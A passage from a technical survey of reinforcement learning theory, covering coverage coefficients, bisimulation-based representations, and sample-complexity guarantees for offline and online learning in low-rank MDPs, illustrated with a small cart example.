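plus terms that shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Those terms, and the number of samples needed before the bound applies, still depend on $\sigma_{\min}(A)$. A second version removes it entirely by using the estimated coverage, which a learner can compute, but replaces $\log(1/\delta)$ with $d + \log(1/\delta)$. With 512 features and $\delta = 0.05$, that makes the bound about 13 times larger.

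### Coverage in the compressed dynamics

The formula for $C^\pi_\phi$ is easier to understand as a statement about a simplified environment. Let $B$ be the matrix that best predicts the next features from the present ones over the data, by linear regression. It is the transpose of the matrix $L$ that governed error growth in the previous section, without regularisation. Now start from $\phi_0$ and apply $B$ again and again, as if it were the true transition rule. If the discounted sum converges, it gives a feature occupancy

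$$\mu_\phi = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t B^t\phi_0, \qquad\text{and}\qquad C^\pi_\phi = \mu_\phi^\top\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\,\mu_\phi$$

This has the same form as the mean-feature coverage $C^{\text{avg}}_\pi$, but it uses the features that the compressed dynamics predict instead of those the target policy encounters.

$C^\pi_\phi$ reduces to familiar coverage measures in three settings. If every state-action pair has its own feature, $B$ is the true transition matrix, $\mu_\phi$ is the occupancy $d^\pi$, and $C^\pi_\phi$ is the average squared density ratio. If the features are Bellman complete, $B$ predicts the expected next features exactly and $C^\pi_\phi$ equals $C^{\text{avg}}_\pi$. If the features only indicate which group a state belongs to, $C^\pi_\phi$ is the average squared density ratio in the environment where each group is merged into a single state.

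A small example, simplified from one by Amortila and colleagues, shows how far apart they can be without completeness. It has three state-action pairs and $\gamma = 0.99$. Pair $x$ has features $(1, 0)$ and leads to pair $z$, which has features $(1.009, 0)$ and ends the run. Pair $y$ has features $(0, 1)$ and also ends the run. A finished run has zero features and zero value. Half the data come from $x$, half from $y$, and none from $z$.

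If the value of $x$ is $\theta_1$, the value of $z$ is $1.009\,\theta_1$. The discounted value of $z$ accounts for 99.9% of the value of $x$, so the reward at $x$ is only $0.001\,\theta_1$. Nearly all the reward arrives at $z$, but the data don't include $z$, so LSTDQ has to estimate $\theta_1$ from the reward at $x$. This multiplies any noise in that reward by 1,000.

The matrices are $\Sigma_D = \mathrm{diag}(0.5, 0.5)$ and $A = \mathrm{diag}(0.0005, 0.5)$. The compressed dynamics multiply the first feature by 1.009 at every step and never stop, because no run in the data ends after $z$.

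| | Runs start at $x$ | Runs start at $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1/\sigma_{\min}(A)$ | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| True mean features | (0.02, 0) | (0, 0.01) |
| Feature occupancy in the compressed dynamics | (10, 0) | (0, 0.01) |
| Mean-feature coverage $C^{\text{avg}}_\pi$ | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |
| Feature-dynamics coverage $C^\pi_\phi$ | 200 | 0.0002 |
| Transitions for an error of $0.1\,V_{\max}$ | 200 million | 200 |

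*The last row ignores constants and the logarithm.*

One problem needs a million times more data than the other, but the smallest singular value does not distinguish them. Mean-feature coverage looks excellent in both columns because it is valid only for complete features.

LSTDQ's estimate can also be read as a reweighted average of the observed rewards. It equals $\mathbb E_D[w\,r]/(1-\gamma)$ with $w(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\phi_0^\top A^{-1}\phi(s,a)$, and $C^\pi_\phi$ is the average of $w^2$. For runs that start at $x$, the weight on $x$ is 20, whereas the true density ratio there is 0.02. The weight is larger because LSTDQ makes up for the missing pair by assuming linearity.

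Amortila and colleagues also found a fairly mild condition under which the coverage is at most 1. The features must include a constant, the discounted sum above must converge, and the mean feature vector must be the same at the start of a run, in the data, and one step later. This condition compares only averages, whereas earlier ones, such as the limit of about 2% per direction in the previous section, compared whole covariance matrices. Data from a different policy would still satisfy it only by coincidence.

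All of this assumes that $Q^\pi$ is exactly linear in the features, which is not true of the cart's merged features.

### Making the data resemble the target policy

The approaches so far accept the mismatch between the data and the target policy and pay for it through a coverage factor. Representation balancing tries to reduce the mismatch in the feature space. Liu, Raghu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, took the idea from causal inference, where researchers have to compare patients who received a treatment with others who differ from them in more than the treatment. They fit a model of rewards and transitions on top of the features, and use an upper bound on the error of the resulting value estimates as the training objective. In simplified form, bounds of this type read

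$$\text{error under the target policy} \;\le\; \text{error on the data} \;+\; \kappa\, D\left(p_D^\phi,\, p_\pi^\phi\right)$$

where $D$ is a distance between the distributions of feature vectors in the data and under the target policy, and $\kappa$ reflects how sharply the model's error can change with the features. Training pushes both terms down together. Liu and colleagues report substantially lower squared errors on standard synthetic problems and in a simulation of HIV treatment.

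The inequality applies only if the feature vector determines the model's error. An encoder that never gives two states the same vector meets this condition, but one that merges states may not. With the cart's merging encoder, both the distance and the error on the data are zero for the policy that always goes straight, yet the prediction is off by 9. A penalty on imbalance favours such an encoder, because merging road and verge is the easiest way to make the two distributions match. Forbidding exact merging does not help much in practice. The encoder can still place the two surfaces very close together, which meets the condition but makes $\kappa$ very large, and nobody measures $\kappa$ during training.

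The 2018 method also compares the policies step by step, using the runs whose actions have so far agreed with the target policy. In long tasks, hardly any such runs are left. In 2021, Lee, Lee and Kim introduced a version that instead weights individual transitions by an estimate of the density ratio between the target policy's long-run occupancy and the data. This version doesn't depend on matching whole action sequences, but it still requires the ratio to be finite, and merged features can make the estimate of the ratio wrong.

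### Grouping pairs by similarity

Balancing can reward merging of any kind. A safer plan is to decide first which state-action pairs have the same value under the target policy, and to merge only those. Pavse and Hanna (2023), in *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation*, do so with a distance they call ROPE:

$$d(s_1,a_1;\,s_2,a_2) = \lvert r(s_1,a_1) - r(s_2,a_2)\rvert + \gamma\,\mathbb E\left[d(s_1',a_1';\,s_2',a_2')\right]$$

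The next states are drawn from the environment, independently for the two pairs, and the next actions come from the target policy. This is on-policy bisimulation, except that it compares state-action pairs instead of states and draws next states independently instead of finding the best matching between them. The independent draws make it much easier to estimate from samples.

Two pairs' values under the target policy can never differ by more than their distance. To see this, follow both pairs forward in time. The difference in value is the discounted sum of expected differences in reward, and the distance adds up the same differences without letting positive and negative ones cancel. Pavse and Hanna go on to show that if a learner merges pairs within a radius $\epsilon$ of each other, for rewards between 0 and 1, the estimated return is off by at most

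$$\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a radius of 0.05 gives an error of at most 10 on a scale of 100.

This bound has no density ratio because it doesn't account for estimation error. It assumes that the learner has the exact distances and the exact values of the merged environment. In practice, a network learns the distances from the data by bootstrapping, so its estimates are unreliable for pairs that don't appear in the data.

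Randomness also weakens the bound. Suppose that every step leads to a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. Two independent copies of the same pair soon receive different rewards, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the distance from a pair to itself is 49.5. No useful radius exists, and the bound comes to 9,900, even though no two values differ by more than 1. Pavse and Hanna point out that self-distances can be positive but are zero when both the environment and the policy are deterministic.

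Their experimental results were better than the theory suggests. They trained an encoder to reproduce the distances, ran FQE on its output, and compared the result with FQE alone and with BCRL on datasets of a million transitions. In the table, an error of 1 means the estimate is as far from the true value as a random policy's return is.

| Dataset | BCRL | FQE | ROPE with FQE |
|---|---|---|---|
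| HalfCheetah, random | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Walker2D, random | 1.02 | Diverged | 0.88 |
| Walker2D, medium | 0.95 | Diverged | 0.46 |
| Walker2D, medium-expert | 0.96 | Diverged | 0.25 |
| Hopper, random | Diverged | Diverged | 0.68 |
| Hopper, medium | 61.2 | Diverged | 0.21 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 9.1 | Diverged | 0.19 |

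ROPE had the lowest error on eight of the nine datasets and never diverged, but its estimates on the random datasets were close to useless. Rewards vary little there, so most distances are near zero and the encoder tends to give all inputs the same features. ROPE's and BCRL's settings were also chosen using the true error, which a real user doesn't know. This is less of a concern because ROPE beat FQE over a wide range of settings on the Walker2D medium dataset. Doubling the size of FQE's network did not stop it from diverging, so the extra capacity of ROPE's encoder does not explain the difference. Clipping FQE's training targets to the range of possible values prevented divergence, but training remained very unstable.

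In 2023 Pavse and Hanna could not say why the features had this effect. A follow-up, Pavse, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations*, gives an explanation for a close relative called KROPE, which replaces the distance with a similarity score. The features must satisfy

$$\phi_1^\top\phi_2 = 1 - \frac{\lvert r_1 - r_2\rvert}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}} + \gamma\,\mathbb E\left[\phi_1'^\top\phi_2'\right]$$

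for every two state-action pairs. Pavse and colleagues prove that such features are Bellman complete and that LSPE converges on them. The algebra behind this is short. Written as matrices over all pairs, the reward part of the equation has no negative eigenvalues. The similarity of present features is therefore at least $\gamma$ times that of the expected next features, in every direction. It follows that the expected next features are a linear function of the present ones, and that one step can stretch them by a factor of at most $1/\sqrt\gamma$. Discounting multiplies this by $\gamma$, so errors shrink by a factor of at least $\sqrt\gamma$ per round.

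So similarity training and BCRL are different ways to get the same property. Pavse and colleagues found that BCRL was sensitive to its settings and KROPE less so. In a comparison with seven other methods, KROPE improved stability and accuracy on 10 of 13 datasets. The proof again applies to an exact solution, which may need as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, and a trained encoder of ordinary size only approximates that solution.

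### Changing the target policy

Each of these objectives depends on the target policy through the action that policy would take in the next state, so features that are complete, balanced or correctly grouped for one policy may not be for another.

The two rooms described earlier differ only in what lies behind their right doors. If the target policy always goes left and the rewards on the way are equal, the two actions that lead into these rooms have the same value, so they can share features. The ROPE distance between them is zero, and BCRL's loss also lets them share a vector. Under a policy that goes right, one action leads to the prize and the other to the pit. The merged features cannot express that policy's Q-function, so the encoder has to be retrained.

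A user who wants to compare 1,000 candidate policies therefore needs, for each policy, features in which its value function is linear. The data must also cover all 1,000 policies. These requirements are harder to meet than the modest increase in sample size. In the main term of the LSTDQ bound, $\log(1/\delta)$ becomes $\log(1000/\delta)$, which at $\delta = 0.05$ means about 3.3 times as much data for the same accuracy.

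## Guarantees when the transitions have low rank

Features trained for one target policy may not work for the next, but features that describe the environment's transitions could work for every policy. For environments whose transition probabilities have low rank, theorists have proved that a learner can find such features from data and bound its error under other policies.

### What low rank means

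In a low-rank MDP, the transition probabilities are inner products of two functions with $d$ outputs each:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \phi^*(s,a)^\top \mu^*(s')$$

The stars mark the environment's true functions, which the learner does not know. A low-rank MDP with known $\phi^*$ is called a linear MDP, and learning in it is much easier. An MDP is called low-rank because its table of transition probabilities, with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each next state, has rank at most $d$.

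The cart's table has rank 2 because every action leads to either the road or the verge. The true features are $(1,0)$ for the three state-action pairs that lead to the road and $(0,1)$ for the three that lead to the verge.

Uehara, Zhang and Sun (2021), in *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs*, describe a more general example, the latent-variable model. Each action leads to one of $d$ hidden situations, with probabilities $\phi^*(s,a)$, and the hidden situation then generates the next observation. In a block MDP, each observation can come from only one hidden situation. A camera may produce millions of images of the road, but the rank stays at 2 as long as none of them could also show the verge. Steier describes low-rank MDPs as a relaxation of block MDPs that lets an observation come from more than one hidden situation. Low-rank MDPs also include environments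 that no small latent-variable model fits, since the entries of $\phi^*$ and $\mu^*$ may be negative.

The true features are useful because they make every Bellman update linear. Substituting the factorisation into the Bellman operator gives

$$(\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\phi^*(s,a)^\top \sum_{s'} \mu^*(s')\, f(s',\pi)$$

The sum depends on $f$ and $\pi$ but not on $s$ or $a$, so it is a weight vector. If the reward is also linear in the features, or is added as an extra feature, the linear functions are Bellman complete for every policy. The cart needs the extra feature because turning at the junction and going straight on the road have the same feature vector, since both lead to the road, but have rewards of 0 and 1.

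True features can also merge pairs safely. Two pairs have the same vector only if they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, so nothing the agent does later can make their futures differ. In the two-room example, the left doors may share a vector because both open onto the same hall, but the right doors must have different vectors whatever the target policy is.

Low rank is a strong assumption. In a deterministic environment, the rank equals the number of different states that actions can lead to. A grid of 100 cells can therefore have rank 100, and a noiseless robot simulator with continuous states has infinite rank. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Computational Barrier* that a broad class of practical environments has approximately low rank, but the theorems below assume exact low rank.

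### From training error to error under a new policy

Suppose a learner fits a transition model $\hat P$ to data with distribution $\rho$. The model's error at a state-action pair is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true next-state probabilities. Standard theory bounds the average squared error over the data, but the guarantee requires a bound on the average over the pairs that a target policy $\pi$ visits. Uehara and colleagues relate the two averages using what they call the one-step-back inequality.

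It applies to any bounded non-negative function $g(s,a)$, such as the model's error. Assume the data follow the occupancy of a behaviour policy $\pi_b$, and let $\omega$ be the largest value of $1/\pi_b(a\mid s)$. If the behaviour policy takes every action at least 10% of the time in every state, $\omega$ is at most 10.

The first step uses the fact that every visit is either the start of a run or the successor of an earlier visit $(\tilde s,\tilde a)$:

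$$\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[g] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{s_0,\,a_0\sim\pi}[g] + \gamma\,\mathbb E_{(\tilde s,\tilde a)\sim d^\pi}\;\mathbb E_{s\sim P(\cdot\mid\tilde s,\tilde a),\; a\sim\pi}[g(s,a)]$$

Next, the factorisation turns the inner average into a linear function of the earlier pair's true features:

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim P(\cdot\mid\tilde s,\tilde a),\; a\sim\pi}[g(s,a)] = \phi^*(\tilde s,\tilde a)^\top w, \qquad w = \sum_{s,a}\mu^*(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,g(s,a)$$

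The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then separates the features from the weights. With $\Sigma_\rho = \mathbb E_\rho[\phi^*\phi^{*\top}]$,

$$\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\left[\phi^{*\top}w\right] \;\le\; \mathbb E_{d^\pi}\left[\sqrt{\phi^{*\top}\Sigma_\rho^{-1}\phi^*}\right]\cdot\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_\rho w}$$

The first factor measures coverage and does not involve $g$. It is at most $\sqrt{d\,C^*_\pi}$, where

$$C^*_\pi = \max_u \frac{u^\top\,\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[\phi^*\phi^{*\top}]\,u}{u^\top\,\mathbb E_\rho[\phi^*\phi^{*\top}]\,u}$$

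is the relative condition number. This is the covariance ratio from the discussion of coverage, computed with the true features.

The second factor involves only the data. Its square is the data average of $(\phi^{*\top}w)^2$, and $\phi^{*\top}w$ is the average of $g$ one step after a recorded pair, with $\pi$ choosing the action. Squaring inside the average instead of outside can only increase it. Letting $\pi_b$ choose the action instead of $\pi$ costs a factor of at most $\omega$. The successors of recorded pairs are then distributed like the data themselves, up to a factor of $1/\gamma$, so

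$$w^\top\Sigma_\rho w \;\le\; \frac{\omega}{\gamma}\,\mathbb E_\rho[g^2]$$

Treating the starting term in the same way and putting the pieces together gives

$$\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[g] \;\le\; \sqrt{\gamma\,\omega\, d\, C^*_\pi\;\mathbb E_\rho[g^2]} \;+\; \sqrt{(1-\gamma)\,\omega\;\mathbb E_\rho[g^2]}$$

The full proof also adds a regularisation term to $\Sigma_\rho$, which this version leaves out.

In the cart example, suppose the behaviour policy takes the expert's action with probability 0.9 and the other action with probability 0.1. Then $\omega = 10$, and 90% of recorded actions lead to the road, so $\Sigma_\rho = \mathrm{diag}(0.9, 0.1)$. The target policy always goes straight, and each of its actions leads to the verge, so its relative condition number is $1/0.1 = 10$. Let $g$ be 1 for going straight on the verge and 0 elsewhere. This state-action pair makes up 0.9% of the data and 90%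 of the target policy's discounted time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is $1.27 + 0.09 = 1.36$, compared with a true average of 0.9.

Most of the slack comes from the factor $d$. Only the target policy's mean feature vector is multiplied by $w$, so the mean-feature coverage $C^{\text{avg}}_\pi$, also computed with the true features, could replace $d\,C^*_\pi$. The first term would then be exactly 0.9.

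### An offline algorithm with learned features

Uehara and colleagues use the inequality to analyse an offline algorithm called REP-LCB, where LCB stands for lower confidence bound. It has three steps. First, it fits the model by maximum likelihood, choosing from a class $\mathcal M$ of candidate pairs the $\hat\phi$ and $\hat\mu$ that make the recorded transitions most probable:

$$(\hat\mu,\hat\phi) = \arg\max_{(\mu,\phi)\in\mathcal M}\;\sum_{i=1}^n \ln\left(\mu(s_i')^\top\phi(s_i,a_i)\right)$$

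Then it measures the uncertainty $\hat u$ at each state-action pair with the learned features, as if they were the true ones:

$$\hat u^2 = \hat\phi^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\phi, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^n\hat\phi_i\,\hat\phi_i^\top$$

Here $\hat\phi$ is the pair's learned feature vector, $\hat\phi_i$ is that of the $i$-th recorded pair, and $\lambda$ is the regularisation strength. The penalty $\hat b$ is $\alpha$ times the uncertainty, capped at 2, where $\alpha$ is a constant the theory specifies.

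Finally, it finds the policy with the highest return in the learned model when the reward is $r - \hat b$. The algorithm assumes a known reward function and finitely many actions.

Penalties of this kind seemed unsafe earlier because wrong features can make an unseen state look familiar. Here too, they are unsafe at individual states. In a linear MDP, the true and estimated models share the features $\phi^*$, so their difference at each state-action pair is linear in those features, and a penalty can bound it. In a low-rank MDP, the learned model uses $\hat\phi$ and the true one uses $\phi^*$, so the difference has no common feature vector to factor out.

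What saves the algorithm is that the learned model is itself a low-rank MDP whose true features are $\hat\phi$. The one-step-back inequality therefore also holds inside the learned model, with $\hat\phi$ in place of $\phi^*$. It bounds the model's average error, over the pairs that a policy visits in the learned model, by the average penalty over the same pairs plus a small remainder. The penalty at one pair covers the model's error at the pairs that follow it, so the two balance only over whole runs. Writing $\hat J_{r-\hat b}(\pi)$ for the penalised return in the learned model, Uehara and colleagues prove that, for every policy at once and up to a constant factor,

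$$\hat J_{r-\hat b}(\pi) - J(\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\omega\,\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)\,n}}$$

Both returns are averages over the starting states. A hospital could therefore trust such an estimate as a cautious figure for its patients as a whole, but the estimate could still be far too high for a rare type of patient if it was too low for the others. A guarantee on the average is enough for choosing the policy with the best average return, but not for certifying that policy's value from a particular starting state.

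To bound how much the chosen policy can lose against a comparator $\pi$, the proof needs the comparator's average penalty and average model error in the real environment. The one-step-back inequality, this time with the true features, bounds both by their averages over the data. There the penalty is small whatever the learned features are, because the sum of $\hat\phi^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\phi$ over the recorded pairs never exceeds $d$. The learned features thus drop out of the result. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it reads

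$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\omega\, d^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C^*_\pi\,\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The guarantee holds for any comparator, including policies that use the whole history. Uehara and Sun point out that such comparators matter when the data do not cover the optimal policy.

Doubling the dimension $d$ with everything else fixed quadruples the bound, so the learner needs 16 times as much data for the same accuracy. One factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from the coverage term, another from the average penalty on the data, and a factor of $d$ from the size of $\alpha$. Doubling $\omega$ requires four times as much data, and doubling $C^*_\pi$ requires twice as much.

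The guarantee again requires an impractical amount of data. In the cart example, with $d = 2$, $\omega = 10$, $C^*_\pi = 10$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a logarithmic term of 10, the learner needs about 160 billion transitions to guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the maximum return, ignoring the constant. A few hundred transitions would be more than enough for a learner that knew there were only three states.

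### Why the behaviour policy must try every action

The theorem requires $\omega$ to be finite even for comparators that the data cover perfectly. Suppose the cart's data come only from the expert, who never takes the other action. The expert's relative condition number is then 1, but $\omega$ is infinite, so the theorem does not guarantee that REP-LCB does as well as the expert.

This failure can happen. A model in which both actions at the junction lead to the road, and going straight always leads to the road, fits the expert's data perfectly, so maximum likelihood can select it if the model class contains it. The model gives $(1,0)$ to every pair that the expert or the always-straight policy visits, so both policies receive the same predicted rewards and penalties. The planner may then choose either policy, even though one of them earns nothing.

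When the data contain the other action 10% of the time, a single recorded trip from the junction to the verge rules this model out, because the model gives that trip probability zero. Uehara and colleagues call the condition mild because it involves only the behaviour policy, not the transitions. It is mild for a recommendation system that randomises some of its choices, but a dataset of doctors' decisions may violate it because doctors never give some treatments to some patients.

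### Collecting data that cover later policies

An online learner can fill gaps in its data by exploring. REP-UCB, the online algorithm by Uehara and colleagues, repeats the three steps of REP-LCB but adds the uncertainty term to the reward as a bonus (UCB stands for upper confidence bound). In each round, it runs the current policy up to a random time step, takes two random actions, and adds both transitions to its data. It then refits the model, recomputes the bonus, and plans a new policy. The random actions ensure that every action appears in the data, so the number of actions $|\mathcal A|$ replaces $\omega$.

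The bonus makes the learned model's value estimates optimistic, again only on average over starting states and up to a small remainder. The chosen policy $\pi_n$ has at least as high an estimated value as the optimal policy, so the loss in round $n$ is at most the amount by which the learned model overestimates the value of $\pi_n$. That amount depends on the bonus and the model error in the states that $\pi_n$ visits. The data therefore have to cover the learner's own policies, which it can run, rather than the comparator, as in the offline case.

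It remains to show that the uncertainty shrinks. The usual proof adds up the bonuses over all rounds, but here the features behind them change whenever the learner refits the model. Uehara and colleagues use the one-step-back inequality to replace the learned features with the true ones, which never change. They then track

$$\phi^{*\top}\Sigma_n^{-1}\phi^*, \qquad \Sigma_n = n\,\mathbb E_{\rho_n}[\phi^*\phi^{*\top}] + \lambda_n I$$

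where $\rho_n$ is the average occupancy of the policies so far. The learner cannot compute this quantity, which appears only in the proof.

For example, suppose there is a single feature with the constant value 1. The first visit contributes 1, the second $1/2$, the third $1/3$, and so on. After 1,000 rounds the total is only about 7.5, so the average contribution is below 0.01. In $d$ dimensions, a policy that visits a poorly covered direction contributes a lot, but its data make later visits in that direction contribute less. The total over $N$ rounds grows only like $d\ln N$, so most rounds contribute little, and a round with little uncertainty has a nearly optimal policy. The algorithm returns a random mixture of all its policies.

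To come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal return, REP-UCB needs on the order of

$$\frac{d^4\,|\mathcal A|^2\,\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, up to further logarithmic factors. FLAMBE, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs $d^7|\mathcal A|^9/\left((1-\gamma)^{22}\varepsilon^{10}\right)$ when its bound is converted to the same setting. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the first requirement by 4 and the second by 1,024. FLAMBE works forward one time step at a time and explores without using the reward, so it also solves a harder problem. Its model is meant to support planning for any reward.

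### Newer bounds and the cost of planning

Later algorithms have reduced these numbers further. Huang, Li and colleagues compare the bounds for problems with $H$ steps and add their own algorithm, Opt-AC. RAFFLE (2023) is a reward-free successor to REP-UCB. MOFFLE (2021) and SpanRL (2023) are model-free, so they need a class that contains $\phi^*$ but no class for $\mu^*$.

| Algorithm | Functions that must lie in a known class | Samples, up to logarithms | Example |
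|---|---|---|---|
| FLAMBE | $\phi^*$ and $\mu^*$ | $H^{22}d^7\lvert\mathcal A\rvert^9/\varepsilon^{10}$ | $2.6\times10^{44}$ |
| MOFFLE | $\phi^*$ | $H^7d^{11}\lvert\mathcal A\rvert^{14}/\varepsilon^2$ | $2.7\times10^{28}$ |
| SpanRL | $\phi^*$ | $H^6d^9\lvert\mathcal A\rvert^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $2.6\times10^{19}$ |
| REP-UCB | $\phi^*$ and $\mu^*$ | $H^7d^4\lvert\mathcal A\rvert^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $1.6\times10^{14}$ |
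| RAFFLE | $\phi^*$ and $\mu^*$ | $H^5d^4\lvert\mathcal A\rvert^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $1.6\times10^{12}$ |
| Opt-AC | $\phi^*$ and $\mu^*$ | $H^5d^3\lvert\mathcal A\rvert^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $1.6\times10^{11}$ |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | | $Hd\lvert\mathcal A\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | $4\times10^4$ |

*The example has 10 dimensions, 10 steps, 4 actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, without constants and logarithms.*

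The best upper bound in the example is still 4 million times the lower bound, so either the algorithms are inefficient or the lower bound is too low.

The bounds count samples and treat the heavy computations as calls to an oracle, a subroutine that is assumed to work. REP-UCB needs an oracle for maximum likelihood and a planner that finds the best policy in the learned model. Uehara and colleagues argue that planning takes polynomial time, because the learned model is linear in features that are already known at that point. Huang, Li and colleagues are less optimistic. They measure the computation in calls to ordinary regression, and the best general reduction they know of requires a regression accuracy proportional to $\varepsilon^2|\mathcal A|^{-2H}$. With 2 actions and 20 steps, the second factor is about $10^{-12}$. This is an upper bound on the computation needed, so it doesn't prove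 that planning must be this hard.

Opt-AC avoids the planner by holding the learned model and bonus fixed and improving the policy from the last step back to the first, evaluating the current policy at each stage. The required regression accuracy is then proportional to $\varepsilon^2/H^2$. A practical variant beat existing methods on most of the standard control tasks tested.

Feature errors do more harm under safety constraints, since the same features have to predict both the reward and the constrained quantity. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) proves the first guarantees for this setting with unknown features. Over $K$ rounds, the total loss of reward and the total constraint violation both grow no faster than $K^{3/4}$. Halving the bound on the average violation therefore takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times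 when the features are known.

The guarantee is limited for safety-critical systems because it bounds only totals across rounds, so rounds that satisfy the constraint by a margin can offset rounds that violate it. The totals also leave out the extra runs with random actions that the algorithm makes to learn features, and there are $2H$ of these for every run included. The experiments train the features with a simpler contrastive method that the theorem does not cover.

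Encoders that all factorise the transitions correctly can still differ in how well they support learning. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning in Low-rank Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that has several such encoders and uses whichever gives the tightest estimate for each state-action pair. The algorithm provably learns faster if, for every pair, at least one encoder gives it a vector within the span of the vectors that the optimal policy visits. Experience of good behaviour then also reduces uncertainty about actions that the optimal policy never takes.

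### Learning where policies go

The factor $\mu^*$ is useful in its own right. The state distribution of a policy at step $h$ is

$$d^\pi_h(s') = \left(\mathbb E_{d^\pi_{h-1}}\left[\phi^*(s,a)\right]\right)^\top\mu^*(s')$$

so it is a linear function of $\mu^*$ for every policy. Huang, Chen and Jiang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features*, call $\mu^*$ the density features and use them to estimate these distributions directly. With accurate estimates, a learner can compute the return for any reward.

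Their offline algorithm learns the ratio between the target policy's state distribution and the data distribution, one step at a time. This ratio can be infinite when coverage is poor, so the algorithm estimates a clipped distribution instead. At each step it caps the state distribution at a fixed multiple of the data distribution and the policy's action probabilities at a fixed multiple of the behaviour policy's, then computes the next step's distribution from the capped versions. The clipped distribution never exceeds the true one, and the two are equal if the data cover the policy well. If rewards are non-negative, the return computed from the clipped distribution is therefore no higher than the true return, up to estimation error. This makes the algorithm pessimistic without a separate penalty.

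Clipping also detects the failure on the expert's data. The expert never goes straight at the junction, so the clipped probability of doing so is zero and the predicted return of the always-straight policy is 0. Because clipping compares action probabilities in actual states, it detects the missing action even when the features merge states. It requires knowing the behaviour policy's action probabilities.

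In online learning, a small set of policies can cover all the others because of the linear form. The state distributions at a given step all lie in a $d$-dimensional space, so we can choose $d$ policies such that every other policy's distribution is a linear combination of theirs, with coefficients between −1 and 1. The probability of any state under another policy is then at most the sum of its probabilities under the $d$ chosen policies, which is $d$ times their average. A dataset that mixes the chosen policies evenly therefore has a concentrability coefficient of at most $d$ for states. If the policies then take a random action, the coefficient is at most $|\mathcal A|d$ for state-action pairs. This proves the bound given earlier on coverability, a property of the environment that Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023. For the cart after its first step, one policy that always reaches the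 road and one that always reaches the verge are enough.

To find these policies, a learner has to know which states each policy reaches, and learning that requires data with good coverage. Huang, Chen and Jiang build the cover one step at a time, using the cover for each step to collect data for the next. But a slight error in an estimated distribution can give a rare state zero probability, which makes the ratio there infinite. In a direct analysis, the error also grows by a factor of $1+d$ at each step, or about 26 billion over 10 steps in 10 dimensions.

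They avoid this by tracking two errors separately. The regression error does not depend on how well the data cover the policy, so it only adds up from step to step. The clipped mass grows at each step by at most $4d$ times the regression error of the step before. Because the clipped mass never feeds back into the regression error, the factor $d$ enters only once. The algorithm needs on the order of $d^5|\mathcal A|^2H^7\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to find a nearly optimal policy in a class $\Pi$ for any reward specified afterwards. It is impractical because it has to estimate a distribution for every policy in the class. Its basic form also assumes that $\mu^*$ is known, though the researchers extend their results to density features learned from a set of candidates.

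### Pretraining a policy for coverage

Maximising coverage is also a practical training objective. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, train a policy without rewards so that its occupancy spreads over as many states as possible. Their method, ROVER, minimises

$$\sum_{s,t} k(s,t)\,d^\pi(s)\,d^\pi(t)$$

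where $k$ measures the similarity of two states' learned features. If every state is similar only to itself, this is the sum of squared occupancies, which is smallest when the policy spends equal time everywhere. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the cart's expert scores $0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 0.82$, and a driver who acts at random scores 0.415.

ROVER predicts occupancies with a learned transition model, whose predicted probabilities sum to almost zero for state-action pairs unlike any in the data. The objective would treat the missing probability as a very low cost, so ROVER sends it to an artificial "sink" state with its own cost. In a test where the model kept only the latest batch of data, a policy trained without the sink kept forgetting and rediscovering the first few rooms. A policy trained with the sink expanded into new rooms and still visited the old ones.

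In small grid environments, ROVER covered the whole space with fewer samples than five earlier methods. Its final policy could cover the space again with about a tenth of the samples. The advantage was less clear in a maze with continuous positions. When the methods received images, ROVER's policy reached 81% of the maze, compared with 65% for the best earlier method and 76% for random actions. When they received positions and velocities instead, ROVER reached 83% and the best earlier method 82%, with standard deviations of 5 and 7 points.

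This kind of coverage depends on the learned features, unlike coverage in the low-rank MDP theorems. If the encoder merges road and verge, the cart's expert and the random driver both score 0.82, and the objective gives no reason to explore the verge. ROVER trains its encoder to predict the next state from the features and the action, which should discourage this once the data contain both surfaces.

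### What the learner has to know in advance

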